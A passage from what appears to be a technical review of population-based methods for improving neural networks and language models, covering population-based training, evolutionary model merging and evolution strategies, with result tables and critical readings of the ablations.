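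|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, the population hardly improved after the first 50 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score.

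The simplest remedy is to delay copying. *IMPALA* allowed none during the first 20 million frames of a game, to avoid very rapid early adaptation. Copying less often also helps. In the robot experiments, most versions that compared agents every 10, 25 or 50 million steps did better than random search, but the best interval differed between robots. Long intervals also leave weak agents training for longer.

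The last column of the table gives the results for a method that avoids that choice. Doulazmi and colleagues divided the 32 agents into four groups, which compared their members every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. If an agent from a slower group outperformed a weak agent in a faster one, the weak agent copied its weights and settings. Weak agents in slower groups copied only the weights of better agents from faster groups, so that a learning rate that had fallen too early couldn't spread to the slower groups. This version had the highest score on all five robots at both stages.

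Dalibard and Jaderberg changed the fitness measure instead. They assumed that if two networks perform equally well and train with similar settings, the one improving faster will reach a higher final score. One group of networks still competes on current score. To judge a network from another group, the scheme trains a copy of it with the settings of the best network in the next greedier group and measures how fast the copy improves. A network with a high learning rate can therefore survive if it is a good starting point for later training at a lower rate. On ImageNet the method reached 76.1%, about the same as the hand-designed schedule. On two simulated robots it learned faster and reached higher final scores than both ordinary population-based training and random search.

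PBPT has some protection of this kind, since it copies only when the gap between variants is large and leaves at least 40 minutes of running time between changes to the same variant. It kept its lead in mean score through the later stages of training. But its ablations don't vary how often the variants are compared, and the runs stop at 66 or 90 hours, so the independent runs could still catch up in longer training.

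### How much comes from copied weights

PBPT's ablations separate copied weights from changing settings, though never both ways on the same benchmark. On Enigmata, one version copied weights but kept every setting fixed. On Nemotron and AppWorld, another version changed the settings of weak variants during training but copied nothing. These are the mean test scores:

| Test | Independent runs | Settings changed, nothing copied | Weights copied, settings fixed | Full PBPT |
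|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata, tuned start | 75.4 | – | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| Enigmata, bad start | 40.9 | – | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| Nemotron, 4B model | 49.3 | 52.2 | – | 60.6 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 77.8 | – | 84.7 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 56.5 | – | 63.2 |

From the tuned start on Enigmata, copying weights accounts for the whole gain in the mean, but the chosen variant was no better than the chosen independent run. From the bad start, copying weights produced 29.2 of the 35.5 points gained (82%), and changing the settings produced the rest. The split was almost the same for the chosen variant (80% and 20%), so copying did lead to a better final model from this start. It presumably worked by replacing collapsing variants with ones that hadn't collapsed.

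On Nemotron, changing settings without copying gave 2.9 of the 11.3 points gained, about a quarter. The rest appeared only when variants could also copy, but the copied weights don't account for all of it, because PBPT copies settings along with them. It also includes the rise in the mean that copying produces automatically. On AppWorld's normal test, changing settings alone gave a tenth of the gain in the mean, but 3.1 of the 8.4 points gained by the chosen variant.

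Xu and colleagues also combined the final Nemotron settings into one fixed set and used it for eight new independent runs. These did better than the original independent runs but worse than PBPT. This agrees with the 2017 result for fixed final settings and has the same limitation, which is that settings that suit the end of training may not suit the beginning. In PBPT's Enigmata run, for example, the learning rate rose early and then fell.

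A small part of the gain may come from the settings used to generate answers rather than from training. PBPT can also mutate the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words when it answers the validation and test questions. With the temperature fixed, the mean on Nemotron was 58.6 instead of 60.6. On AppWorld, fixing the temperature and the limit on answer length lowered the means by two to three points. The repeat of the full Nemotron run differed from the original by 0.8 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

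In the ImageNet experiments, Dalibard and Jaderberg took the full sequence of settings that led to each population's best network and used it to train a new network from scratch, with no copying. The new networks reached 71.7% for ordinary population-based training and 76.5% for the improved version, compared with 70.9% and 76.1% for the original networks. The new networks trained on slightly more images, but the results are close enough to suggest that the copied weights contributed almost nothing beyond the settings. PBPT lacks a similar test, which would show how much of its gain the changing settings could produce without copying.

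Copied weights probably matter more in reinforcement learning because luck plays a larger part there. Two runs with the same settings can end far apart if one happens to find a good strategy early, and copying gives that strategy to the other variants. When Doulazmi and colleagues fixed all settings and copied only weights, ordinary population-based training beat 32 independent agents on HalfCheetah and Walker2D but could do worse than them on other robots. The version with several intervals improved performance significantly under the same restriction. The independent language-model runs also varied widely. On Nemotron, the run with the highest validation score reached 56.8 on the test, and the one with the lowest reached 44.5.

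None of these experiments includes a control that copies variants at random, so they compare copying good variants with copying nothing. Random copying would also let variants inherit training from one another, but it would spread a collapsed model as readily as a healthy one, so it is unlikely to explain the recovery from bad settings on Enigmata. The experiments don't measure how much of the smaller gains from tuned settings depends on choosing the parent by its score.

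## Merging good models to make new ones

Merging makes a new model by combining the weights of two or more existing ones. Unlike population-based training, which trains copies further to make new variants, merging needs no training, so most of the computation goes into scoring the result. Zhang and colleagues completed a whole GENOME run on the DROP reading test in about 800 seconds on a single A100 GPU.

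### Averaging weights

The simplest merge averages two models weight by weight:

θ_new = λ θ₁ + (1 − λ) θ₂

Here θ is the full list of a model's weights, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the first model's share. Both models need the same architecture, and usually the same base model. The units inside a neural network can change places without affecting its output, so unit 7 in one independently trained network may do the job of unit 212 in another. Averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base normally keep its arrangement of units, so weights in the same position still do roughly the same job.

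Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, describe a common way to write merges of models fine-tuned from the same base. A fine-tuned model's task vector is its weights minus the base's weights, τ = θ − θ_base. The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of the task vectors. Suppose a weight is 1.00 in the base, 1.30 in a mathematics specialist and 1.00 in a coding specialist. Averaging the two specialists equally gives 1.15, which keeps half of the mathematics specialist's change. If the coding specialist had instead moved the weight to 0.70, the average would be 1.00 and the two changes would cancel. In an equal average of ten specialists, a change that only one of them made shrinks to a tenth of its size.

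Two refinements are meant to limit this damage. TIES-Merging keeps only each model's largest changes, picks the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE deletes a random fraction p of each model's changes and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps their expected total the same.

Merging two LoRA adapters may not give a plain average of the two models. A LoRA adapter stores its change to the model as the product of two small matrices, and GENOME's formula averages the adapter's stored numbers. If the scheme averages each matrix separately in equal shares, the product contains only a quarter of each parent's change, plus two cross terms found in neither parent.

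### GENOME's settings

Zhang and colleagues trained their ten experts on separate parts of Tulu-v2, a public collection of instructions and answers. The parts include code, scientific literature and step-by-step reasoning, and range from about 1,000 to 112,000 examples. The population has ten variants, and a run lasts ten generations. The merging rate is 0.3, so about three pairs of parents produce an offspring in each generation. Each variant also has a 30% chance of mutation, which adds random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001 to about a fifth of its weights. A run therefore scores roughly 70 variants.

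Like fitness-proportional selection, GENOME's fitness-weighted merging only slightly favors the better parent when scores are close. For example, parents that score 35 and 30 contribute 54% and 46% of their offspring's weights. Most of the selection probably comes from the elite rule, which always keeps the top scorers.

GENOME+ adds two operations. The first, succession, gives each variant a second set of numbers, initially random and the same size as its adapter. In every generation, the scheme recomputes this set as about 45% of its old value, plus 14% of the set of the best variant so far and 14% of the current best variant's, minus 7% of the worst variant's. It then adds 95% of the result to the adapter. This moves variants towards the successful members of the population and away from the worst.

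The second operation, the ensemble, is used only after evolution has finished. The three variants with the highest selection scores answer each question, and the ensemble returns the majority answer. When answers are free text, as on DROP, it returns the answer most similar to the other two.

### The result on DROP

The largest advertised gain, 54.8%, comes from DROP:

| Method | DROP score |
|---|---|
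| Three best experts, pooled | 19.75 |
| Fitness-weighted average of all ten experts | 22.60 |
| Best expert | 30.40 |
| GENOME | 35.28 |
| LoraHub | 35.32 |
| GENOME+ without its ensemble | 37.00 |
| GENOME+ | 47.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 47.50 |

The 54.8% gain is relative, and equals a lead of 16.7 points for GENOME+ over the best expert. GENOME led by 4.9 points, or 16%. Both methods' scores are averages of five runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points for GENOME and 5.4 for GENOME+. The standard error of GENOME's average is therefore about 2.8 points, so chance could explain much of its lead over the best expert, but not GENOME+'s lead.

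LoraHub, an earlier method, searches only for the best proportions in which to mix the ten experts, whereas GENOME breeds whole adapters. LoraHub matched GENOME on DROP but scored 46.47 to GENOME's 49.34 on GSM8K.

The ensemble adds ten points to GENOME+, but an ensemble of the three best experts without evolution scored far below the best expert alone. This is probably because the second and third experts are much weaker on DROP, and two similar wrong answers are chosen over a right one. Selection and merging fill the population with relatives of good variants, so an ensemble of three no longer has weak members. Some of the ten points may therefore come indirectly from selection, although the score for the ensemble without evolution is from a single run.

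Ordinary fine-tuning matched GENOME+ on DROP with one model instead of three. But it scored zero on five of the other eleven tests, where training on answers without reasoning taught the model little and often left its output in a format that the marking program couldn't read. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on examples with reasoning written by GPT-5, a much stronger model. In a single run, it scored 54.50 on DROP and beat GENOME on seven of the 12 tests. GENOME's advantage is therefore mostly that it requires no gradients or written reasoning, though it does require ten trained experts to start from.

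The gains also appear in larger models. On DROP, GENOME raised the best expert's score from 50.00 to 56.20 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 61.20 to 66.60 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the MATH test with the Llama model, a single fitness-weighted average of all ten experts achieved most of the gain, scoring 31.60, compared with 24.00 for the best expert and 32.65 for GENOME. But with the Qwen model, the same kind of average scored 34.30 on MATH, below the best expert's 36.60, while GENOME reached 42.23.

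### What the ablations isolate

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of GENOME+ to see how much its score fell. The 2025 preprint reports the ablations on three tests, and the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 reports six. The table gives the average relative loss:

| Change to GENOME+ | Three tests (2025) | Six tests (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of survivors | 14.68% | 10.57% |
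| No ensemble | 11.27% | 11.47% |
| No succession | 7.94% | 5.87% |
| No initial mixing | 7.84% | 5.97% |
| No mutation | 4.72% | 3.95% |
| No merging | 3.65% | 4.23% |
| No merging or mutation | – | 12.47% |

The scores on the original three tests are the same in both versions. The average loss from random selection fell because random selection lowered scores by only 6.5% on the added tests, which cover reasoning, emotion recognition and multilingual mathematics. In the published version, removing the ensemble lowers scores more than randomizing selection does.

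In the random-selection ablation, fitness apparently still determined which variants became parents, which ones the others moved towards, and which three answered at the end. The ablation therefore probably understates how much GENOME+ depends on scores. It also isn't a clean test of copying, because it removes the elite rule too.

Removing both merging and mutation lowers performance by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone (8.2%). Either operation can apparently supply most of the new variants that selection needs, but when both are removed, only succession can produce them. On DROP, GENOME+ scored 38.60 with selection but no merging or mutation, and 38.50 with merging and mutation but random selection. Selection and variation each added about 8.5 points on that benchmark, but only when the other was present.

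The small losses are harder to interpret. Removing merging lowered the DROP score by 2.0 points and removing mutation lowered it by 3.2. Both losses are smaller than the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is about 3.4 points if the ablated runs varied as much as the full ones. In a separate series of about 500 runs on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, increasing the merging rate from 0.1 to 1.0 raised the score by about half a point, while the same increase in the mutation rate lowered it by about 0.3 points.

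GENOME also did nearly as well when it selected variants using 20 questions instead of 200. Its average fell from 35.28 to 33.75 on DROP and from 27.77 to 26.27 on MMLU-Pro, and hardly changed on MATH. Zhang and colleagues present this as robustness, but a score on 20 questions has a standard error of eight to ten points, so it is only precise enough to reject very bad variants. Either the variants differ a great deal, or much of GENOME's gain doesn't depend on choosing them accurately.

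The 36% gain that Zhang and colleagues report on BBH, a reasoning test, is unreliable because it may rest on a copying error. The best expert scores 30.22 on both BBH and MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test, and three other baselines also have identical scores on the two tests. One of those baselines, the average of all ten experts, scores 31.82 on BBH in this comparison but 38.30 in a separate experiment.

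### Schemes that select something else

Akiba and colleagues, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, evolve recipes for merging models. A recipe specifies, for each layer, how much each source model contributes and how many of its changes to keep. The CMA-ES algorithm draws a batch of recipes from a bell-shaped distribution, scores the merged models, and shifts the distribution towards the better recipes. The source models stay fixed, and no merged model becomes a parent.

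A second kind of recipe changes the order in which text passes through the models' layers, without changing the weights. With 64 layers to choose from and 60 steps, there would be 65⁶⁰ possible paths, far too many to search. So Akiba and colleagues line up all the layers in their original order, repeat the line several times, and use evolution to switch each layer on or off.

The search produced a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. It has seven billion weights, but it outscored some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its ability to solve these problems as one that neither parent had. It is perhaps better called a combination, since one parent supplied the Japanese and the other the mathematics.

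*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) introduces M2N2, a later scheme from Sakana AI. Most merging recipes have fixed boundaries, for example one mixing proportion per layer, but M2N2 lets the boundaries evolve as well. It also changes the goal, which is normally the total score over all examples, so that selection promotes diverse solutions. Under a plain total, a variant that solves a few problems no other variant can solve may lose to one that does slightly better on the problems they all solve. Merging gains most from parents with different strengths, so discarding the first variant would mean losing a useful parent.

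Evolver, from Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models*, never copies one variant over another. To make an offspring, it adds half the difference between two randomly chosen variants to a parent, and then resets about half of the weights to the parent's values. The offspring replaces that parent only if it scores higher on a development set. In one experiment, Du and colleagues merged five models that had each learnt to classify emotions in a different kind of text. These are the average scores across all five kinds, for several base models:

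| Base model | Best single model | Plain average | Evolver | TIES | TIES with Evolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 34.08 | 39.47 | 41.25 | 41.24 | 43.16 |
| MiniCPM | 37.23 | 42.44 | 44.76 | 45.81 | 46.24 |
| RoBERTa-base | 29.27 | 23.18 | 33.27 | 39.66 | 41.33 |
| GPT-2 | 26.76 | 21.54 | 23.41 | 32.11 | 33.56 |
| DeBERTa-large | 31.93 | 3.75 | 23.90 | 39.22 | 40.61 |

Evolver always beat the plain average, but it ended below the best single model for GPT-2 and DeBERTa-large. A rule that accepts only higher development scores can't finish below its best starting model on the development set, so either the gains failed to carry over to the test questions or the scheme averages the population at the end. TIES, which handles conflicting changes but involves no selection, matched or beat Evolver with every base model, so handling conflicts well mattered more in this experiment than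 selecting offspring. Adding evolution to TIES gained another 0.4 to 1.9 points.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Swarms*, don't remove weak models either. Each model moves through the space of possible weights with a velocity v, which the scheme recomputes at every step:

v ← (1/C) [a·v + b·(p − x) + c·(g − x) − d·(g_w − x)]

In this formula, x is the model's current weights, p is the best version of that model so far, and g and g_w are the best and worst versions found so far across all models. The factors a, b, c and d are partly random, and C is their sum. Each model keeps some of its old direction while it moves towards p and g and away from g_w. The scheme returns g at the end. The model that finished best often did not start as the best, so a rule that deletes the lowest scorers early might have removed it.

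Feng and colleagues started with ten adapters for a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model and expanded them to 20 by mixing pairs. On the GSM8K test questions, the best original adapter scored 23.7%, a plain average of all ten scored 35.2%, and their search method, Model Swarms, scored 45.9%. Averaging alone therefore gave about half of the gain. They also ran the search many times with different settings and reported the model with the best validation score, so some of the remaining gain may come from the extra attempts.

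Most of the gains held up on test questions. On eight of the nine benchmarks, the average lead over the best expert was 11.1 points on validation questions and 9.6 on test questions. On MMLU-Pro, the lead shrank from 8.6 points to 2.3. In their own comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that GENOME+ beat Model Swarms by 10.75% on average, but they gave Model Swarms ten models and ten steps, while the original experiments used 20 models and up to 50 steps. GENOME+ also used three models to answer, while Model Swarms used one. GENOME itself led Model Swarms by only 0.8 points on DROP.

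The schemes differ in what the score decides:

| Scheme | What the score decides |
|---|---|
| GENOME | Which adapters become parents, how much each contributes, and which survive |
| Sakana AI's recipe search | Which merging recipes the next batch should resemble |
| M2N2 | Which merged models survive, with a goal that promotes diversity |
| Evolver | Whether an offspring replaces its own parent |
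| Model Swarms | Which saved models attract or repel the others |

Of these, GENOME comes closest to copying the successful variants. The others show that scores can guide merging without good variants replacing bad ones.

### When a merge beats its parents

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, tested merging on tasks where each parent's strengths were known. He trained three adapters for the same base model, one each on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and used a verifier to mark the answers. On easy tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the merged model scored 0.87 overall and the best specialist scored 0.81. The merged model scored higher in all three training runs. It also scored higher than the best specialist with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.65 against 0.59) and with a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another laboratory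 (0.66 against 0.61).

The overall score averages the three kinds of task, so a specialist strong at only one is at a disadvantage. The merged models won mainly because they were competent at all three. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, the merge scored 0.32 on its weakest kind of task, compared with 0.13 for the best specialist.

On harder tasks, this advantage disappeared. The seven-billion-weight merge and its best parent both scored 0.41, while sending each question to the right specialist (routing) scored 0.50 and did better in every run. The 1.7-billion-weight model scored 0.17 when merged and 0.33 with routing. Gilestro attributes this to dilution, since each specialist's changes count for only a third in an average of three adapters. The larger base model could already do most of what the easy tasks required, and the merge scored a perfect 1.00 on two of the three kinds, so dilution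 did little harm there. On the hard tasks, the model needed the full change. However, routing requires keeping all three adapters and identifying the kind of question received, which is simple in this test but may not be in ordinary use.

Choosing among several merges also helped. Gilestro made batches of offspring with random mixing proportions and kept the one that did best on validation questions. On the hard tasks, the selected offspring beat a merge with preset proportions in every run, including one where the preset merge failed badly. The selection was not repeated over generations, and none of these experiments measures what further rounds would add.

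### Why some merges fail

Gilestro's experiments suggest that two models merge badly because they have learnt to answer the same kind of question in incompatible ways, not because training has moved their weights far apart.

In one experiment, the instruction to sort a list didn't give a direction, and one parent learnt to sort upwards while the other learnt to sort downwards. When all of the shared training conflicted in this way, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on the sorting questions in three runs, while the parents scored between 0.23 and 0.25. Some loss is inevitable because no single model can follow both conventions for the same prompt. But the merged models did worse than either parent, so they hadn't just adopted one parent's convention. The opposite changes may partly cancel, as in the example where 1.30 and 0.70 average to the base's 1.00.

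Longer training on different tasks had the opposite effect. Gilestro trained specialists on separate skills for one to 12 passes through the data. More passes moved their weights further apart, but the merged model's score on the parents' own tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.95. Specialists with separate skills can have very different weights without having to give opposite answers to the same question. Gilestro notes that other researchers found longer training harms merging, so this result may not hold for every task or merging method.

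He used small image classifiers to separate the effect of conflict from that of rearranged units. For two networks trained on the same task from different random starts, realigning their units cut the extra error from averaging them from 0.04 to 0.001. For two networks that had learnt conflicting labels for the same images, the extra error was 0.50 both before and after realignment. In another test, each network learnt classes that the other lacked. Each scored about 0.50 on the full set of classes, but the network made by averaging them scored 0.955, even after 6.4 times the original amount of training.

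Gilestro then tried to predict merge damage for 39 pairs of language-model specialists. He asked both parents the same questions and counted how often their answers differed. This count had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the loss from merging (1 would be a perfect ranking). The similarity of the parents' weight changes initially had a higher correlation, 0.60. But the pairs with conflicting answers had also trained on the same prompts, which made their weight changes similar, and the correlation fell to 0.03 when he added pairs that shared prompts without any conflict. The 39 pairs are too few to show that any predictor is significantly better than another, and they come from only 13 training conditions with three runs each.

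Conflicting formats may also explain some of GENOME's results. Its experts come from ten datasets that probably differ in how they phrase answers, and DROP counts only exact matches. That could be one reason why averaging all ten experts scored 22.60 on DROP when the best expert scored 30.40, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Comparing the parents' answers takes little compute and would avoid some bad merges, but with a correlation of 0.45 it would still miss many. Scoring each offspring and keeping the parent whenever it does better can catch more of them. Gilestro's six-generation experiment, in which lineages that had to merge every time eventually collapsed, suggests that this safeguard matters more as merging continues.

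## Combining many perturbed copies instead of copying the best

Evolution strategies make many randomly altered copies of one model, score them all, use the scores to work out a single small change to the original, and then discard the copies. None of the copies has to be good. Merging, by contrast, usually starts from models that are each good at something, and a cautious scheme rejects any offspring that scores below its parent.

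### The update

Each generation has one parent with weights θ. The scheme makes N offspring by adding noise to every weight, so that offspring i has the weights θ + σεᵢ. Here εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. After scoring the offspring, the scheme standardises their scores:

zᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s

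Rᵢ is the score of offspring i, and R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the N scores. The new parent is

θ_new = θ + (α/N)(z₁ε₁ + z₂ε₂ + … + z_Nε_N)

where α is the step size, often set to half of σ. An offspring that scores above average pulls the parent towards its own random change, and one that scores below average pushes the parent away from its change. The result resembles a merge of all the offspring in which the worse ones have negative shares. The parent's own score appears nowhere in the formula.

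Suppose the parent scores 70 and its four offspring score 60, 62, 64 and 66. The offspring have a mean of 63 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so their weights in the update are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Replacing the parent with the best offspring would lower the score to 66. An elite rule would reject all four offspring and keep the parent, with its score of 70.

The weighted update can do better. Suppose that any random change of this size does damage that lowers the model's score by 7 points, and that the direction of the change contributes −3, −1, 1 or 3 points, which gives the four scores above. Suppose also that the direction's contribution is proportional to the length of the change, and the damage to the length squared. With α at half of σ, the update is one eighth of the weighted sum of the four changes, and its direction contributes (1.34 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 + 1.34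 × 3) / 8 = 1.12 points. Random changes to billions of weights are nearly at right angles to one another, so they partly average out, and the combined change is a quarter as long as each of the four. It therefore does a sixteenth of the damage, or 0.44 points, and the new parent scores about 70.7.

Half of those 1.12 points come from the two worst offspring, because moving away from a bad change helps as much as moving towards a good one. Copying only the best offspring would discard the information from the worst ones.

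### Accuracy compared with reinforcement learning

Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab reported in 2025 that this update can train all the weights of a language model with 30 offspring per generation. Earlier work had typically used 10,000 or more offspring on networks with at most a few million weights.

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. They compared evolution strategies with two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the above-average ones more likely. Every method used the same number of evaluations of training questions. Averaged over Qwen and Llama models with between half a billion and eight billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 points, compared with about 21 for GRPO and 17.9 for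 PPO. The smallest Qwen model reached 14.4% with evolution strategies and 0.3% with either PPO or GRPO. The team tuned the reinforcement-learning settings for each model but used the same evolution-strategy settings throughout, so the gap probably isn't due to poorly tuned baselines.

A later comparison found a much smaller gap. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a newer Qwen model with four billion weights on 200 questions from each of four tasks:

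| Task | Base model | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 generations | Evolution strategies, 300 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading (yes/no questions) | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

This study tuned both methods, and evolution strategies led by 1.5 to 5.2 points after 300 generations. The large lead in the first study may therefore depend on the models or the training set-up. Both studies show that a population of random changes can train a language model about as well as gradients can, at least on narrow tasks.

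### Improvement when every offspring is worse

The four-offspring example describes something that happens in real training runs. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, also from Cognizant, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on Countdown and on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. Each run lasted 500 generations of 30 offspring. The team scored every offspring on the same 800 problems and also scored the parent, which the method doesn't require.

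At first, a substantial fraction of the offspring beat the parent. Partway through, that fraction fell to about zero and stayed there for long stretches, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened with OLMo 2, another seven-billion-weight language model, on Sudoku, and with a small image classifier that started from random weights. Scoring on more problems made the effect stronger, so noisy scores don't fully explain it. The team measured improvement on the training problems, but they note that the effect can also appear on held-out ones.

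The offspring do badly because of curvature. As training proceeds, the parent moves towards a region where a random change in almost any direction lowers the score. To measure this, Dailey and colleagues took saved versions of the parent and made 300 random changes to each, at several sizes. Around the untrained model, larger changes made the scores more varied but hardly altered their mean. After 100 generations, larger changes clearly lowered the mean. After 500, the offspring on Sudoku scored several standard deviations below the parent at the noise size used in training (σ = 0.001).

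The offspring's ranking still contains useful information. Random changes to seven billion weights have almost the same length, with a relative spread of less than one part in 100,000. If the landscape curves about equally in every direction, the curvature lowers each offspring's score by nearly the same amount, and standardising the scores removes this shared loss. The remaining differences partly reflect the direction of each change. Dailey and colleagues checked this by applying the same 300 changes at different sizes. Changes that did relatively well at a large size tended to do so at a small one, even when every large change left the model worse than the parent.

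Smaller changes would produce more offspring that beat the parent, but training with them was much slower. Even a tiny change to the weights can flip a few answers and shift the score, and when the changes are small, these shifts hide the differences between good and bad directions. Training therefore worked best with noise large enough that the offspring were bad but easier to tell apart.

### How averaging removes noise

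Dailey and colleagues split the update into movement along the gradient, which they call signal, and movement at right angles to it, which they call noise. If the score changes linearly with the weights and the scoring is exact, a model with d weights has an expected signal and a typical noise of

signal = α

noise = α√((d − 1) / N)

A single offspring's weighted change has the same expected signal, but its noise is α√(d − 1). Averaging N offspring doesn't change the expected signal and divides the noise by √N, which is about 5.5 for 30 offspring. With seven billion weights and 30 offspring, the parent still moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as along the gradient.

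The signal is smaller when the landscape is curved and jagged:

signal = α‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + σ²·tr(Q²)/2 + n²/σ²)

In this formula, ‖g‖ is the gradient's steepness, tr(Q²) is the squared curvature summed over all directions, and n is the size of the jaggedness. The last term dominates when σ is too small, and the curvature term dominates when σ is too large. The best value satisfies σ⁴ = 2n²/tr(Q²). At that value, every offspring can easily be worse than the parent. If 100 directions share the curvature equally and the gradient explains little of the spread in scores, the average offspring scores five standard deviations below the parent.

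The expected improvement of the parent is roughly

signal × ‖g‖ − α²·tr(Q) / (2N)

The second term is the damage from the noise. A larger population reduces that damage but doesn't increase the signal, so the benefit of adding offspring should level off. Dailey and colleagues tested this by drawing 30 separate updates at each of several population sizes. On Sudoku, the average improvement levelled off at about 30 offspring, though the updates kept getting shorter as the population grew.

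The figure of 15,000 assumes that the plateau means the signal has reached its maximum of α. But a plateau only shows that the damage from noise has become small. Curvature and jaggedness could still be weakening the signal, in which case the true ratio would be higher than 15,000.

### Following only the best of 30

Dailey and colleagues also tested how much of the progress comes from the winner. In each generation they found the best of the 30 random changes, shrank it to the length of an ordinary update (about an eleventh of its original length with their settings), and applied it to the parent. The parent improved over 500 generations, but clearly less than with the ordinary update.

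In the linear model, the best offspring's change points in a useful direction, but the other offspring contribute most of the progress. The best of 30 offspring scores about 2.04 standard deviations above their mean. Once shrunk, its change is expected to move the parent 2.04/√30, or 37%, as far along the gradient as the full update does, with the same amount of noise. In the four-offspring example, the winning change shortened to a quarter raises the parent from 70 to 70.3, while the weighted update raises it to 70.7.

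This is evidence against a common explanation of why population methods work, that each generation must contain a better variant for selection to spread. It is weaker evidence about genetic algorithms, because the ablation applies only a small fraction of the best change and never adopts the best model. A genetic algorithm that adopted the best model at this noise size would replace the parent with a worse one, but its designer could use smaller mutations or keep the parent until an offspring beats it. Dailey and colleagues didn't test either option. The offspring here also differ only by random noise, whereas the specialists in GENOME and the variants in population-based training differ in what they have learnt, so copying a winner there may transfer much more.

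A control that follows a randomly chosen change would also help. If the 30 changes were equally good, this control should make no progress on average. It is safe to assume no progress late in training, when a random step usually does harm, but that may be wrong at the start.

### Good variants around pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured solution density, the probability that a random change to a model with no training on the task raises its score by at least a chosen margin. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this density rose steadily with model size. On some tasks, more than half of the random changes improved accuracy. Gan and Isola call the region around a model a thicket when it contains many improvements, and a needle in a haystack when improvements are rare, as they are around small or untrained models.

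Most of the improved variants are specialists, so a change that helps with arithmetic may hurt chemistry. Gan and Isola scored 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that a variant's rank on one task predicted its rank on another less well as the models got larger.

These findings fit the early part of the paradox runs, where many offspring beat the parent. They don't contradict the later part, because Gan and Isola searched around the pretrained weights, and the ridge appears only after training has made the easy improvements. A scheme that copies winners may therefore work well for the first few generations and then stall unless its changes get smaller.

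Gan and Isola turned the observation into RandOpt, a method with a single round of selection. It makes up to 5,000 random variants, keeps the 50 that score highest on a small training set, and returns their majority answer. With the same training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of up to eight billion weights. The best single variant did much worse than the 50 together, so combining their answers accounts for a large part of the result.

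Pooling also helps the other methods. On Countdown with a seven-billion-weight OLMo model, majority votes over 50 answers brought PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies to about 79%. RandOpt reached 70% in one run with 2,000 variants and 50 votes, though that run was meant to show speed and took 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors. Selection does matter within RandOpt. In tests on Countdown, the best fraction to keep shrank as the population grew, which wouldn't happen if pooling alone produced the gains.

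Some of the improvement is also fairly superficial. With RandOpt, a three-billion-weight Qwen model answered 86.7% of GSM8K questions correctly. On 19.0% of all questions, RandOpt fixed only the format of a right answer that the strict marking program had rejected. On another 12.3%, it corrected a wrong answer. Format fixes therefore made up about 60% of the newly accepted answers, and they were also a large share of GRPO's gains on the same test.

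Training the base model on the 50 winners' answers combines them into one model. For the three-billion-weight model, this gave 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% for the vote and 79.8% for the base. A single model could therefore learn part of the vote's improvement, using about 2% of the compute of the original search.

If good directions are denser around larger models, evolution strategies should need fewer offspring to train them. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found some support for this on GSM8K. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training score after 300 updates by 3.5 points for a model with 0.5 billion weights, 0.5 points for one with 1.5 billion, and 0.3 points for one with 3 billion. The larger models also started closer to the maximum score, which may partly explain their smaller drops.

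### The range of problems solved

Two groups have tested whether evolution strategies leave a model able to solve more problems than reinforcement learning does, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Ba and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six benchmarks, then trained a fourth on harder mathematics and tested it on four. They matched the computation of the two methods. These are the average scores:

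| Model | Base, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@1 | Evolution strategies, pass@1 | Base, pass@32 | GRPO, pass@32 | Evolution strategies, pass@32 |
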